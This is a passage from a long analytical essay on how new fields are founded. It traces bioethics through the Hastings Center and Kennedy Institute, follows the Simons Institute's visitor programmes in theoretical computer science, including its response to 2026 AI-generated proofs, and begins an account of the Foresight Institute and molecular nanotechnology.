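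After the Second World War, doctors gained treatments that raised questions they could not answer from their medical training. *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?* (Aulisio, 2016) describes a case from Seattle in the early 1960s. Belding Scribner had developed a permanent shunt that let doctors connect a patient to a dialysis machine repeatedly, which kept people with kidney failure alive. His centre had 17 places and far more candidates. Doctors could tell who needed dialysis, but they had no medical basis for choosing between a young mother and an old banker. Scribner therefore appointed a committee of a surgeon and several lay people, including a minister, a housewife and a labour leader, to choose. They considered each candidate's income, marital status and future potential. When Scribner described the committee at a media convention, there was an outcry, and critics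 named it the God Committee.

In 1966 Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesiology at Harvard, published examples of experiments whose subjects had not known the risks. He expected his fellow doctors to correct this themselves. In 1967 the South African surgeon Christiaan Barnard transplanted a beating heart from a patient with irreversible brain damage, and doctors had to decide whether such a donor was already dead. In 1972 the *New York Times* reported on the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had deceived African American men into enrolling and then followed their untreated syphilis for forty years. According to Muehlhauser, most of the medical profession saw such problems as a distraction from its work, and theologians and philosophers began to study them full time.

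### Two kinds of centre

Daniel Callahan, a philosopher, came to bioethics while researching a book on abortion. In an essay that The Hastings Center published for its fiftieth anniversary, he recalled a frustrating doctorate at Harvard, where he wanted to ask what a good life is and a professor told him, "We don't do that kind of thing now." He became a magazine editor and later got a Ford Foundation grant to write the book. His research covered law, medicine and public policy, and in the library of the New York Academy of Medicine he kept noticing articles on new ethical problems. He suggested an interdisciplinary institute to Willard Gaylin, a psychiatrist who lived in the same town. Neither man had run an organization or raised money before. They founded the Hastings Center in 1969, on the second floor of Callahan's house.

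Callahan deliberately kept the Center outside the universities because, according to the encyclopedia article *Bioethics Centers*, he feared that academic ties would make it lose its interdisciplinary character. The fear was reasonable, since a theologian and a lawyer at a university of that time would have belonged to different departments, and each would have needed their own discipline's approval for promotion.

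André Hellegers, an obstetrician at Georgetown University in Washington, complained instead that people discussed the ethics of reproductive medicine at conferences and professional meetings, but hardly anyone studied it continuously. He and the university's president approached the Kennedy Foundation in December 1970, and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened the following July. Georgetown's announcement, which Muehlhauser lists among his sources, put the foundation's gift at $1.35 million. The institute set up faculty chairs and ran a degree programme with the university's philosophy department. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. The Santa Fe Institute also wanted professors and doctoral students, but it would have had to build a university to get them, whereas Hellegers already worked at one.

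The Hastings Center used money from the Rockefeller Foundation and others to hire researchers, organize workshops and bring in visiting scholars. Its first major project was on brain death and how doctors should determine that someone has died. It also started the *Hastings Center Report*, which soon became the leading journal on bioethics.

Some of the Center's influence came through people who had spent time there. In replies to Callahan's essay, several of them described how they had started. One philosopher who spent 1984 there wrote that the affiliation was enough for people like the writer to get job offers from medical schools. Another had been looking for freelance editing work in the town and ended up editing the *Report* and writing books. Robert Veatch, one of the first people Callahan mentored, appears in the Kennedy Institute of Ethics' *KIE History* as one of that institute's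 own scholars. The replies come from grateful friends, and visitors who left the field had little reason to write one. Still, a medical school that hires a philosopher has created the kind of post that complexity science lacked.

The Kennedy Institute put much of its effort into reference works and teaching. It built a large research library, edited an encyclopedia and a bibliography of bioethics, held classes and produced television programmes. The bibliography was useful to people in the field, who came from theology, law, philosophy and medicine and who each knew only part of the literature. Callahan had found his way through that literature by browsing.

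Most later centres followed the Kennedy model. Dozens opened over the next thirty years, almost all of them inside universities, and from the 1980s many were in academic medical centres. The independent Hastings Center provided a meeting place and a journal, while universities supplied the degrees and most of the jobs. The Hastings Center probably could not have founded the field alone, because it would have had the same trouble training successors as Santa Fe.

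### The Belmont Report and the principles textbook

Both centres were open before the Tuskegee study became a scandal. In 1974 Congress responded to the scandal by setting up a national commission for the protection of people who take part in research. Part of its job was to identify the basic ethical principles for such research, and its answer, the Belmont Report of 1979, has three:

- Respect for persons: people should take part only if they understand what they are joining and agree to it.
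- Beneficence: researchers should keep the risks as low as they can and justify them by the likely benefits.
- Justice: the same groups should not bear the burdens of research while others get the benefits.

The Tuskegee researchers had violated all three. They deceived the men, subjected them to painful procedures while leaving their disease untreated, and chose them from a group with little power to object.

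Tom Beauchamp, the report's main author, was also writing a textbook with James Childress. Both were early scholars at the Kennedy Institute. Their *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* came out in 1979 and applied four principles to medicine as a whole: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice. The principles can conflict. If a patient refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons and will die without it, respect for autonomy favours accepting the refusal, but beneficence favours treatment. Beauchamp and Childress did not rank the principles, so a doctor has to weigh them in each case.

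The market for Beauchamp and Childress's textbook had not existed ten years earlier. Robert Baker, a historian Muehlhauser quotes, explains that publishers had no reason to produce a medical ethics textbook until medical schools required a course in the subject. When schools began to require one, the book was ready for instructors to use. Medical students and the early members of hospital ethics committees therefore learned to talk about autonomy and beneficence much more than the AMA's code.

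Scholars at the Kennedy Institute, which opened in 1971, wrote the government's principles and the standard textbook by the end of that decade, and outsiders used both. This is the best evidence that the institutes influenced the field, because it depends on particular people and dates. In 1968 the government would have found plenty of people who had spoken about medical ethics at a conference, but few who worked on it full time.

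### Courses in medical schools

The usual evidence that medical schools took up bioethics comes from two figures in Baker's history. In a 1972 survey of 102 American medical schools, none of the 94 that replied required a course in medical ethics. In 1984, Baker writes, 84 percent of schools required one during the first two years.

The two figures are probably not comparable. The encyclopedia article *Bioethics Education* gives the same 84 percent, from a study published in 1985, but describes it as the share of schools with "some form of human values curricula" in the first two years. That is a much looser category than a required course in medical ethics. In 1972, only 15 of the 94 schools said they offered no ethics instruction, so by a similarly loose standard the share was already 84 percent. Most of the other 79 touched on ethics in courses on subjects such as legal medicine or psychiatry.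 A school with a values curriculum was presumably doing more than that, so ethics teaching probably did grow between the two dates, but these figures can't show how much.

Surveys that asked about requirements or formal courses provide better evidence. In 1974, 97 of 107 responding schools reported teaching medical ethics, but only six required students to have any exposure to it. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Ethics Education in U.S. Medical Schools Curricula* (2022) states that Johns Hopkins became the first school with ethics in its curriculum in 1977, but the 1974 survey casts doubt on this. The same article reports that about 79 percent of schools had a formal ethics course by 2002. In 2008, all 59 schools in one dataset required coursework in bioethics. Requirements therefore did go from rare to nearly universal, but more slowly than Baker's two figures suggest. The Association of American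 Medical Colleges also helped by making knowledge of ethical principles a learning goal for accredited schools in 1998.

### Committees in hospitals

A New Jersey court case was one of the early influences that led hospitals to set up ethics committees. In 1975 Karen Quinlan, who was 21, fell into a vegetative state after a drug overdose. Her parents eventually asked the hospital to take her off the respirator. Its doctors and administrators refused because they, like the AMA, considered this euthanasia. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in the parents' favour, and added that the family and doctors should consult the hospital's "Ethics Committee". The judges took this idea from an article by a physician, Karen Teel. According to Heitman (1995), in *Institutional Ethics Committees*, they wrongly inferred from it that hospitals commonly had such committees.

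Hardly any hospitals had set up ethics committees when the Hastings Center held a conference in 1977 to discuss what they might be for. The Center's journal also published some of the first commentaries on them. A second national body, the President's Commission on medical ethics, took up the question in its 1983 report on life-sustaining treatment. An appendix to that report included a model law for setting up committees, which Prosnitz drafted in *Hospital Ethics Committees*, and a national survey by the psychiatrist Stuart Youngner and four colleagues.

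Youngner's team telephoned a random sample of 400 hospitals with more than 200 beds and 202 smaller ones. They counted a committee only if it could take part in decisions about individual patients before doctors withheld or withdrew life support. Of 25 hospitals that seemed to have a committee, eight did not meet this definition. The remaining 17 were all large hospitals, and made up 4.3 percent of the large hospitals in the sample. After weighting for the number of large and small hospitals nationally, the team estimated that about 1 percent of all American hospitals had a committee. The Quinlan decision had prompted 71 percent of the committees in New Jersey, but only 10 percent of those in other states.

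Baker compares the 4.3 percent with a figure of 60 percent for 1985, which would be a very large increase in two or three years. But Heitman traces the 60 percent to a different survey, by a society for patient representatives within the American Hospital Association. That society had already found committees in 26 percent of responding hospitals in 1983, probably because it used a looser definition or heard mainly from interested hospitals. The comparable increase is therefore from 26 to 60 percent. Even this is uncertain, because the number of nonteaching hospitals with a committee fell by almost 10 percent between the society's two surveys even though the overall share rose, which suggests that different hospitals replied.

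Other writers date the 60 percent figure later. The encyclopedia article *Clinical Ethics* gives 1987, and *The Status of Hospital Ethics Committees in Pennsylvania* (1998) attributes it to a survey from 1989. A regional count makes the later dates more plausible. Maryland passed a law in 1987 that required hospitals to have ethics committees. In a survey two years later, 55 of 63 hospitals in Maryland had one, as did 14 of 18 in the District of Columbia and 29 of 114 in Virginia. In total, about half of these hospitals had committees four years after the national figure had supposedly reached 60 percent, even though Maryland required them.

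The regional figures also show that a law can raise the share of hospitals with a committee, though the District of Columbia reached 78 percent without a law. Size seems to have mattered too, since hospitals with fewer than 250 beds were unlikely to have a committee. Many administrators in Virginia and the District said they saw no need for one.

Accreditation came too late to explain the growth of hospital ethics committees in the 1980s. Baker dates the accreditation standard to 1988, but may have had in mind an earlier recommendation. Heitman and Aulisio both date the requirement to 1992, and Heitman adds that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, announced it in late 1990 and enforced it from 1 January 1992. Hospitals also didn't strictly need a committee to comply. McGee, Spanogle and Penny explain in *Successes and Failures of Hospital Ethics Committees* that the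 Joint Commission wanted some means of dealing with ethical concerns, which could also be a consultant or a forum.

Fear of the courts and the federal government better explains the earlier growth. In 1983 the government issued the "Baby Doe" rules, under which leaving a severely impaired newborn untreated could count as discrimination. The American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Hospital Association challenged the rules in court and proposed local committees as an alternative to federal investigators. By the mid-1980s even the AMA, which had opposed ethics committees, supported them, because doctors could see that a committee of colleagues was better for them than a judge.

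More than 90 percent of hospitals had an ethics committee by the late 1990s, and *Data on Ethics Programs Fill Knowledge Gap* (2021) describes a survey of 600 hospitals in which 97 percent had an ethics programme. Many of the committees did very little. The committees Youngner's team found in 1982 reviewed about one case a year on average. According to American Medical News (2008), almost all general hospitals offered ethics consultation or were starting to by 1999 and 2000, but the median service had handled three cases in the previous year. Heitman had predicted that hospitals that set up a committee mainly to satisfy the accreditors would not have an active one for some time.

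### Philanthropy and the vacuum

Muehlhauser estimates early funding at $10 million to $20 million, including the Rockefeller Foundation's support for Hastings and the Kennedy Foundation's for Georgetown. The Kennedy Foundation also paid for programmes at Harvard's School of Public Health and the University of Wisconsin's medical school, and the Russell Sage Foundation supported a less influential institute, the Society for Health and Human Values. After inflation, his estimate is probably somewhat less than the European Commission spent on complexity projects. Muehlhauser thinks the funders "likely played a major role", but mostly did the obvious things and got lucky in how much these achieved. He could not tell whether they had a strategy or just responded to good applications. He warns that his whole summary of the history might be substantially wrong.

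If Baker is right, the philosophers and theologians were lucky, and won authority mainly because nobody else was competing for it. For most of the twentieth century the American Medical Association (AMA) declined to make authoritative statements on ethics, so legislators, judges and officials who needed them in the 1970s had to ask other people. Baker compares this to Prohibition, when the ban on alcohol created an opening for cola makers. He adds that the AMA was busy in these years opposing Medicare, Medicaid and the racial integration of medicine.

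Baker supports his explanation by comparing America with Europe. Europe had the same dialysis machines, transplants and respirators, so new technology alone can't explain why bioethics became so powerful in America. In Europe, he argues, medical societies had never stopped making ethical judgements. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the terms of euthanasia with the legal authorities, and bioethicists had no part in any major decision. The question of who should get dialysis had caused an outcry in Seattle, but Britain's National Health Service settled it without public debate by reserving dialysis for younger patients.

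The comparison is good because it holds the technology constant, but much else differed between the countries. The British could ration dialysis quietly because one public service ran the hospitals and paid for the machines. An American hospital that did the same could have faced a lawsuit or lost patients to a competitor. So the British case may reflect who paid for treatment more than doctors' moral authority. The Dutch case is stronger, since the doctors themselves did the negotiating, but it covers only one country and one question.

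The dates also make it hard to treat the vacuum as a complete explanation. The AMA adopted its hands-off approach in 1903, and nobody filled the gap for over sixty years. Baker can reply that the gap did not matter until new treatments and scandals made the questions urgent. That is plausible, but it would make the vacuum only one of several conditions.

It is also unclear what the vacuum explains. Baker claims only that Europe's bioethicists were second-tier authorities, and the first World Congress of Bioethics met in the Netherlands in 1992. A field can exist without winning jurisdiction. The doctors' absence may therefore explain why American bioethicists had so much influence on commissions and courses, and the institutes why there were trained people with a journal and a textbook to fill the gap. Without the institutes, lawyers might have filled it, and medical ethics might now be a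 branch of health law.

Separating the two explanations would require a country where donors founded an early, well-funded centre but doctors kept their authority over ethics. If bioethicists there stayed marginal, Baker's explanation would look much stronger. Baker's comparison doesn't include such a case. The available evidence suggests that the vacuum mattered more than these particular institutes, because demand for some kind of ethical expert would have existed without them.

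### Who pays the ethicist

Critics have asked what bioethics gave up in return for this influence. In *Bioethics in America* (2000), Tina Stevens argues that bioethicists helped medical authority more than they challenged it, because reassuring the public that somebody was watching let doctors and researchers carry on much as before. This reflects an old worry that experts will find it hard to condemn what an institution does if they depend on it for their salary.

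Some of the evidence from hospitals supports her. On the committees that Youngner's team studied, physicians held about 57 percent of the seats, and three committees had no other members. Only 19 percent had guidelines that let patients attend, and only 25 percent let patients request a meeting. Asked about the committees' benefits, 60 percent of the chairs mentioned legal protection for the hospital and its staff. The chairs thought the committees were less effective at giving patients and families more influence. Prosnitz's model law would have given patients more access by letting them request a review of any decision with ethical implications. But it would also have presumed that staff who followed the committee's advice were not liable.

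However, these committees existed before most hospitals had heard of bioethics, so they are evidence of what hospitals wanted from ethics advice, not of how trained bioethicists give it. Muehlhauser mentions that early bioethicists annoyed many doctors, partly because they were more cautious about new medical techniques than the doctors were. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that early bioethicists' main function was reassurance. The realistic alternative to an ethicist on the payroll is also sometimes a committee like Seattle's, which considered people's net worth, rather than an independent critic.

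Where bioethicists worked may have influenced them more subtly than their salaries did. Once centres moved into medical schools, their members had to publish in medical and scientific journals to be promoted. From the mid-1990s, as *Bioethics Centers* describes, they did more empirical research, and by the early 2000s social scientists and clinicians made up the majority at some centres. A medical journal is much more likely to publish a study of how often doctors discuss resuscitation with patients than an essay on whether medicine should try to extend life indefinitely, so the promotion standards could change which questions bioethicists asked without anyone being dishonest.

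The sociologist John Evans has a related objection to the principles themselves. He argues that the theologians who dominated early debates on human genetic engineering asked what goals people ought to pursue, whereas later bioethicists took a few goals as given and asked only whether a technique served them. Suppose parents could choose their children's height. A committee using the four principles would ask whether the procedure was safe, whether the parents had agreed and whether poor families could have it too. It might never ask whether parents should want to choose. Evans thinks government commissions encouraged the change, because officials need a method that looks neutral and produces an answer. His later book, *The History and Future of Bioethics* (2011), describes the rivalry between groups in bioethics as a struggle for jurisdiction.

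Callahan had similar misgivings about the field he had helped to create. *Looking back* (Cook, 2015) presents him as a reminder of a broader, more communitarian bioethics than the dominant kind, which frames issues in terms of autonomy and individual rights. In his most controversial book, *Setting Limits* (1987), Callahan asked how much of society's resources should go to the health of the elderly, a question that a patient's right to choose does little to answer.

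A defender of the principles can reply that a public commission has to reach conclusions that Catholics, Jews and atheists can all accept, and that they will agree on informed consent long before they agree on the purpose of human life. Beauchamp and Childress also intended the principles as a starting point for judgement, so a committee that uses them as a checklist isn't a fair test of their method. These replies work well against the charge that the principles are wrong, but less well against Evans's point that some questions disappear from public debate if the only people with a recognized right to answer them use a method that excludes those questions. The AMA's critics had made much the same complaint about doctors.

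The employers that give a new field secure jobs can also capture it. Complexity scientists have never had to worry much about this, but bioethicists have to worry about hospitals, and auditors of AI companies would be in a similar position if laws required the companies to pay for outside audits. The Hastings Center's independence gives it a lasting advantage because no hospital can close it, although the donors and grants it depends on have their own influence.

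### Both centres, and the field, in 2026

The Hastings Center took the name Hastings Center for Bioethics in 2025 and has a strategic plan that runs to 2029. It publishes two journals, the *Hastings Center Report* and *Ethics & Human Research*. Philanthropy typically provides 45 percent of its revenue, according to The Hastings Center's *Who We Are*. The center remains small. Wikipedia's *Hastings Center for Bioethics* lists revenue of $4.2 million and expenses of $4.5 million for 2022, and those expenses were about a quarter of what the Santa Fe Institute spent in 2024. The Kennedy Institute is still part of Georgetown and has its own journal. Its library is working with the university's library to digitize the history of bioethics, including interviews with the institute's founders.

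Bioethics has met the test of having independent funders and research groups for decades. The National Endowment for the Humanities was already supporting it alongside the foundations in the early years. By the start of this century, most major American universities and medical schools had a bioethics centre, institute or programme, and new ones were opening around the world. If both original centres closed, three journals would need a new home and the field might lose an important library, but most bioethicists would still have their jobs.

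Bioethics differs most clearly from complexity science in its training. In 2003 there were more than sixty master's programmes in bioethics. The first generation of bioethicists all came from other disciplines, but *Bioethics Centers* predicted that future scholars would need a master's degree or doctorate in bioethics itself. A field that requires its own degrees no longer relies on other departments to supply its members, as complexity science always has.

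The field also has many journals, conferences and societies that no longer depend on the centres. Outside the field, medical schools need people to teach a required subject, and hospitals need a way to handle ethical disputes if they want accreditation. These needs create stronger demand than a bank's curiosity about complexity. But the 97 percent of hospitals with an ethics programme do not necessarily employ an ethicist, because programmes vary in staffing and pay, and one that handles three cases a year has little need for a full-time specialist. The steadiest demand probably comes from teaching and the regulation of research.

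Bioethicists mostly agree on what their main problems are. In his anniversary essay, Callahan noted that most of the Hastings Center's early topics were still current fifty years later: care at the end of life, research on human subjects, genetics, reproduction, and the cost and fairness of health care. Of the topics he listed, only population growth had faded. Bioethicists agree much less on the answers, and some, including Callahan, have doubted that the dominant method is the right one. These doubters could stay in the field, whereas they might have had to leave a school of thought.

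## The Simons Institute and theoretical computer science

The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2012. Theoretical computer science already had degrees, conferences and jobs by then, whereas nobody could take a degree in bioethics when the Hastings Center opened. Theoretical computer scientists study what computers can and cannot do, and how much time, memory or randomness a task requires. They work mainly by mathematical proof, so a typical result is that a certain method always finds the best answer, or that no fast method can.

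Like the Santa Fe Institute, the Simons Institute relies on visitors, but its visitors return to departments that hire people in their field. Comparing the two helps separate the effects of a visitor programme from those of the field around it.

Yang (2012), in Berkeley's press release *$60 million Simons Foundation grant to launch theory of computing institute*, writes that the field developed over the previous half century. Universities had also tried centres for it before. Lipton (2012), a theorist on the new institute's advisory board, suggests in *A Thank-You to Jim Simons* that Cornell perhaps pioneered such centres a quarter of a century earlier. His one quibble with the press release was its claim that the money would "establish" Berkeley as the world centre of the field, because he thought Berkeley was already one of the great centres.

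The idea for the institute came from a meeting in December 2009. The Simons Foundation, the charity of the mathematician and hedge fund founder Jim Simons and his wife Marilyn, asked leading computer scientists what their field needed most. Their first choice was a large institute where they could work together, according to the Simons Foundation's *Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing*. Sampath Kannan, who sat on the panel that later chose Berkeley, said that most theorists were working "in isolation". This complaint was much milder than those behind Santa Fe and the Hastings Center. Nobody seems to have objected to theorists meeting more often, so the project met none of the resistance that Frickel and Gross require of a scientific movement.

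Several universities competed to host the institute, and Berkeley won. The foundation gave $60 million for ten years, and the institute formally began on 1 July 2012. The university contributed a former chemistry building in the middle of the campus and places for several graduate students (SIAM News, *Berkeley Tops Competition for Simons Institute in Theoretical CS*, 2012). In 2020 the foundation promised another $35.5 million for 2022 to June 2032 (Computational Complexity, *Simons Institute Gets Another Decade*, 2020). In 2023 a related funder, Simons Foundation International, gave $40 million and pledged to match a further $25 million (The Daily Californian, *A game changer*, 2023). If these are all separate gifts, they come to $135.5 million before any matching.

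The institute therefore depends on one family's philanthropy far more than Santa Fe depends on any single donor. This is a risk for the institute, but the risk to the field is small because nearly all theorists would keep their jobs if the money stopped in 2032, though they would lose a good place to meet.

### One semester

Researchers anywhere can propose a topic for a programme. A scientific advisory board chooses among the proposals about two years ahead, and a small group of organizers runs each programme. Two programmes usually run at the same time for a semester, with shorter ones in the summer. The original plan was for about 60 scientists at a time, including 16 postdocs. By 2023 each programme had about 80 people.

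The plan provided for only four permanent faculty. Two were the director, Richard Karp, and his deputy, Alistair Sinclair. The other two were to be senior scientists with broad enough knowledge to mentor younger visitors whatever the semester's topic.

A programme typically opens with a "boot camp", a week of tutorials that gives people from different specialties a common vocabulary. Workshops of up to a week follow and bring in more visitors. The rest of the time is for research and conversation. Lance Fortnow, a theorist who had worked on Chicago's losing bid to host the institute, wrote on the Computational Complexity blog that he avoided the workshops when he visited. He thought the institute was at its best when strong researchers "just talk, work and socialize together". At the end of the semester the participants leave, and a new group arrives to work on a different topic.

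The institute's programmes may leave material behind when they end. One of the spring 2017 programmes was on pseudorandomness, the study of how to make bits that look random to any fast computer program from little true randomness. Its companion site, the Simons Institute's *Pseudorandomness* (2017), has reading lists for newcomers and open problems from two of the workshops, one of them on cryptography with weak sources of randomness. A student anywhere could start from these lists, but the institute doesn't employ anyone to solve the remaining problems.

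### Foundations of Machine Learning

The other programme that semester was Foundations of Machine Learning. Its six organizers included Sanjeev Arora, Peter Bartlett and Santosh Vempala, according to *Saturday Morning Videos* (2017), a weekly selection of recorded talks on the blog Nuit Blanche. Elad Hazan of Princeton opened the boot camp on 23 January with lectures on optimization, which in machine learning means adjusting a model's parameters to reduce its errors. Andreas Krause of ETH Zürich and Stefanie Jegelka of MIT taught submodularity, a mathematical version of diminishing returns. For instance, a tenth thermometer in a building adds less information about the temperature than a second. For problems with this structure, repeatedly choosing the best next item often gives provably good results.

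In May, Vempala and four others ran a workshop on computational challenges in machine learning. Nuit Blanche reproduced its aims, which covered algorithms for large-scale learning, including Bayesian estimation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The institute also posted a talk that month on adaptive data analysis. An analyst who keeps trying new ideas on the same data, each based on earlier results, will eventually find a pattern that is pure chance. Standard statistical guarantees assume that the analyst chose the question before looking at the data, so theorists want to know how many questions the analyst can choose afterwards and still answer reliably.

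The programme brought "over fifty scientists" to Berkeley, according to *Machine Learning Today and Tomorrow*, the Simons Institute's description of a panel for the university's open day. That figure is the institute's own, and the blog mostly passed on the institute's announcements and videos. All these accounts date from the semester itself, too early to credit it with any papers. They are good evidence of who taught and what the group discussed, but they give no evidence that the semester led to work its members would not otherwise have done.

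Broader praise for the institute has a similar weakness. Venkatesan Guruswami told The Daily Californian that for many researchers the experience "has been transformational", but he was the interim director. The development director, whose job is to raise money, mentioned testimonials. Fortnow is a more credible source because his side lost the competition and he still wrote that the theory community had won. However, he belongs to that community, which the institute serves.

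Counting papers that thank the institute would help only a little, because the researchers might have written the same papers without visiting, particularly in a subject growing as fast as machine learning. A more convincing study would compare the chosen programmes with proposals that the board narrowly rejected. If the people in the chosen programmes later formed more lasting collaborations than the people who would have attended the rejected ones, the semester probably made a difference. Co-authorship records of the kind Bettencourt and Kaiser used would be enough to check this.

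### Rotation and ownership

Rotating its researchers makes it hard for the institute to become a single school of thought. It has almost no permanent researchers who could settle on a favourite method and hire people who share it. Visitors must also satisfy colleagues at home, who may never have been to Berkeley. The institute can also drop a bad topic easily, since an unsuccessful programme takes up one semester, whereas Santa Fe's search for a general theory lasted about ten years.

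However, rotation does not guarantee openness. The same few dozen people could propose the topics, choose them and attend, and the building would still look full of visitors. Counting first-time participants would show whether this happens. The semester format also excludes people who can't leave home for months. Fortnow never managed to attend a full programme because he became a department chair just as the institute opened. Some of the 2023 gift was meant to help researchers with small children or elderly parents.

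The more serious drawback is that nobody at the institute is responsible for a problem once the semester ends. One of the four big questions Berkeley announced for the new institute in 2012 was how the diversity of life evolved in only four billion years. The institute scheduled a programme on evolutionary biology for early 2014 to address it. Sinclair told the Simons Foundation, "we hope those interactions will persist beyond these semester-long programs." The institute could not ensure that they would, because it had no posts for a biologist and a theorist who wanted to continue working together.

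This matters less for questions that theorists already work on. The most famous is P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Theorists in many departments will return to it whether or not Berkeley holds another workshop. A theorist who becomes interested in evolution has a harder time, since colleagues at home may not care about the biology, and biologists may not be able to judge the proofs. Young complexity scientists had the same trouble with physics departments. Rotation therefore suits problems that belong to an established field better than cross-cutting problems, which by definition belong to no single field.

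The institute does have some ways to keep a group together. In summer 2024, for example, it held an "extended reunion" on the theoretical foundations of computer systems. A reunion can revive a collaboration that people have kept up in their spare time, but it doesn't fund that work in the years between.

### AI-generated proofs

In 2026, AI systems began to solve problems that theorists had worked on for years. Goldberg (2026) writes in *Mathematics and AI* that she did not believe this until she saw it herself at the end of July. In early October, OpenAI released manuscripts with claimed solutions to 372 major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A board that picks its topics two years ahead could not have planned a programme for this.

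The people already at the institute could respond at once. One of the 372 was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed. It concerns systems of equations of the form

$$x_i - x_j = b_{ij} \pmod p,$$

where the numbers wrap around after $p$, as hours do on a clock. Such a system can contradict itself. If $x_1 - x_2 = 1$ and $x_2 - x_3 = 1$, then $x_1 - x_3$ must be 2, so on any clock with more than two hours a third equation that sets it to 0 must fail. The conjecture covers large systems in which some choice of values satisfies 99 percent of the equations. It states that for a large enough $p$, even finding values that satisfy 1 percent of them is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can quickly check. If it is true, then for many practical optimization problems no fast method can beat a known level of approximation, unless P equals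 NP.

Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She was on sabbatical at the Simons Institute when OpenAI published its proof. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* that she spent nearly all of the next few weeks trying to understand it with Khot, other colleagues and an OpenAI model. Aaronson is her husband, so he saw this firsthand but is hardly neutral. The proof came with a computer-checkable version, but the written account was very hard to follow. By the end of October, Moshkovitz had given two whiteboard talks at the institute explaining the proof's main ideas, and she planned to repeat them in Austin the following week.

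The institute gave Moshkovitz time free of other duties and an expert audience in the same building, which is about the best a visitor institute can offer. But she was already working on the problem while employed by her university, and she continued after the visit. She would have been working on the conjecture even without the institute.

The institute has also hosted discussion of what theorists should do next. *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026* (siddevic, 2026) describes a session there led by Hsin-Yuan Huang and says nearly everyone agrees the questions are urgent. Goldberg worries most about training, because PhD students learn by solving problems of moderate difficulty and departments judge them by the problems they solve. If next month's model can do four years of a student's work in minutes, she sees no good way to choose a thesis topic, and she says many young people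 are leaving. There is still a job market for theorists. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, published their yearly forecast for it in November, and a week later a post on how departments should judge theorists now. Berkeley is a natural place to argue about that, but the institute doesn't grant tenure, so individual departments would have to change the rules.

In late October OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which hundreds of studies rely on. The hypothesis holds that for some problems a computer can do little better than try nearly every possible answer. According to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), three researchers are helping to organize an independent review: Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California San Diego, who proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams of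 MIT, who had long doubted it. People who disagreed about whether the hypothesis was true agreed within days that the claims needed checking and on who might check them. Complexity scientists would find it difficult to reach such agreement because they agree on much less to begin with.

Theorists have also taken up questions from AI safety in their own venues. *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI* (2026), a workshop at STOC, one of the field's main conferences, covered how to trace a model's behaviour to its training data and how to align AI systems with people who want different things. Its organizers complained that generative AI had developed largely without theorists. An established field can add such a topic to an existing conference, but whether anyone works on it for years depends, as with evolution, on who will employ them.

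### New areas and older ones

The institute's best chance to found something new was what Karp called the "computational lens", the idea that cells, markets and magnets all carry out computations that theorists can study. But his own examples were older than the institute. He told SIAM News that Christos Papadimitriou and two colleagues had found that it is intractable to compute a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Their result gives economists a reason to doubt that real markets always reach such an equilibrium. The press release likewise listed quantum computing among the areas to which Berkeley's researchers had already contributed.

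No research area clearly began at the institute. It has probably sped up several existing ones, since theorists keep spending semesters there and Moshkovitz's few weeks show how this can happen, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. The way the institute chooses topics also makes it unlikely to start a new area. A proposal needs organizers whom the board trusts and enough researchers to fill a semester, and a subject with 80 people willing to come to Berkeley is already well established.

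## The Foresight Institute and molecular nanotechnology

K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, when its subject had too little material to fill a semester. That year Drexler also published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about machines that would build things by putting molecules in exact places. He called this nanotechnology. The word now covers much of chemistry and materials science, and Congress has authorized billions of dollars for research under that name, but hardly any of the money has gone to the machines Drexler had in mind.

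### Building by position

Chemists usually make a molecule by mixing ingredients in a liquid. The ingredients collide at random, and their shapes and reactivity determine which bonds form. Drexler proposed that a machine could instead hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot on the object being built. He calls this mechanosynthesis. In one design, a tool carries a carbon atom on its tip, attached by a double bond. The machine pushes the carbon into a strained bond on the object, twists the tool a quarter turn to break half of the double bond, and pulls the tool away to break the other half, leaving the carbon behind. A machine that repeated such steps could, in principle, build a solid object with every atom in a planned position.

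In *Engines of Creation* Drexler imagined swarms of microscopic "assemblers", some of which could copy themselves. He later proposed a factory about the size of a microwave oven instead, according to *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, the Foresight Institute's history of its own work. The factory would turn pure industrial chemicals into products made of diamond and sapphire. Drexler expected it to be extremely productive because small parts travel shorter distances. An arm that is a million times shorter but moves at the same speed can make a million times as many strokes per second.

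Most people now use "nanotechnology" to mean something much broader than molecular nanotechnology. The National Academies describe it as an enabling technology with many uses, at a scale of about 100 nanometres or less (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). A stain-resistant coating can qualify, although nobody placed its molecules one by one. This broad meaning is nearly as old as Drexler's book. In November 1987 the institute objected to a British trade journal that defined the word by size alone.

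### Publicity, conferences and prizes

Drexler published a technical paper in 1981, before his popular book *Engines of Creation*. The paper proposed that chemists start with proteins, the molecular machinery of living cells, and redesign them over several generations into machines that could handle other materials. But *Engines of Creation* reached a much wider audience. It also covered cell repair, the settlement of space and the danger, known as "grey goo", that self-copying machines might destroy life on Earth. Drexler was then a research affiliate at MIT and lacked the standing that Frickel and Gross expect of people who start a movement. He made his detailed technical case in an MIT doctoral thesis in 1991 and in *Nanosystems* (1992), the book based on it.

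The institute concedes that the grey goo scenario kept many scientists from taking the proposal seriously. These scientists did not want the public to expect medical miracles they couldn't yet see how to build, or to blame them for dangers they thought impossible.

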